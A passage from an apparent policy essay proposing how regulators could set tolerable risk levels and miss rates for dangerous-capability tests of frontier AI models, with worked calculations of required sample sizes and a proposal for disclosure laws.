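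The nuclear commission left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Instead, it describes a group of attackers with certain skills and weapons and requires plants to be able to defend against them. An AI regulator could likewise define the attacker that tests must represent, such as a novice with six months, $50,000 and access to the model without its filters. Two companies with the same miss rate would then at least be testing for the same danger.

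### Dividing the work

A public body could set the tolerable risk, independent evaluators could estimate how often tests go wrong, and developers could show that they meet the limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations in other fields usually choose their criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before they analyse the risks.

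Suppose a public body decides that missed capabilities in all new models together may add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. If it expects 20 major releases, it could allow each one 1 in 200,000, much as aviation regulators divided their total among 100 failures. With the same chances as in the earlier formula for risk, 10% that a model is dangerous and 1% that a missed one leads to catastrophe, the tolerated miss rate is

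0.000005 / (0.10 × 0.01) = 0.005, or 0.5%

To show directly, at 95% confidence, that a test misses no more than 0.5% of dangerous models, an evaluator would have to run it on 598 models known to be dangerous and catch all of them. If basic safeguards on every model cut the chance that a miss leads to catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, the tolerated miss rate would rise to 5%. Showing that rate would take 59 dangerous models, but evaluators cannot get even that many for pandemic weapons.

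The calculation also shows how a developer could regain control of the standard. If it persuaded the regulator that its model had a 1% rather than a 10% chance of being dangerous, its test could miss dangerous models ten times as often and still meet the limit. The regulator should therefore get that estimate from people with no stake in the release. The evaluators would also have to publish how they scored borderline answers and where they stopped testing.

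The public body would need to choose a default for cases where nobody can show that the limit has been met. Keeping strong safeguards on the model seems better than banning it, because the developer could still release it and would have a reason to improve the test. The default could be stricter for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish.

This arrangement would still be vulnerable to political pressure, and the first limits would probably be wrong. But a legislature could start more modestly by requiring each developer to publish the miss rate it tolerates for each capability, the harm it had in mind and its evidence that its tests meet that rate. To avoid encouraging vague targets, the law could penalise a developer for misreporting its evidence or abandoning its test plan, but not for reporting that it fell short of its target. If one company then published a rate of 1 in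 10 and another 1 in 1,000, legislators would have figures to debate when they set a common limit.
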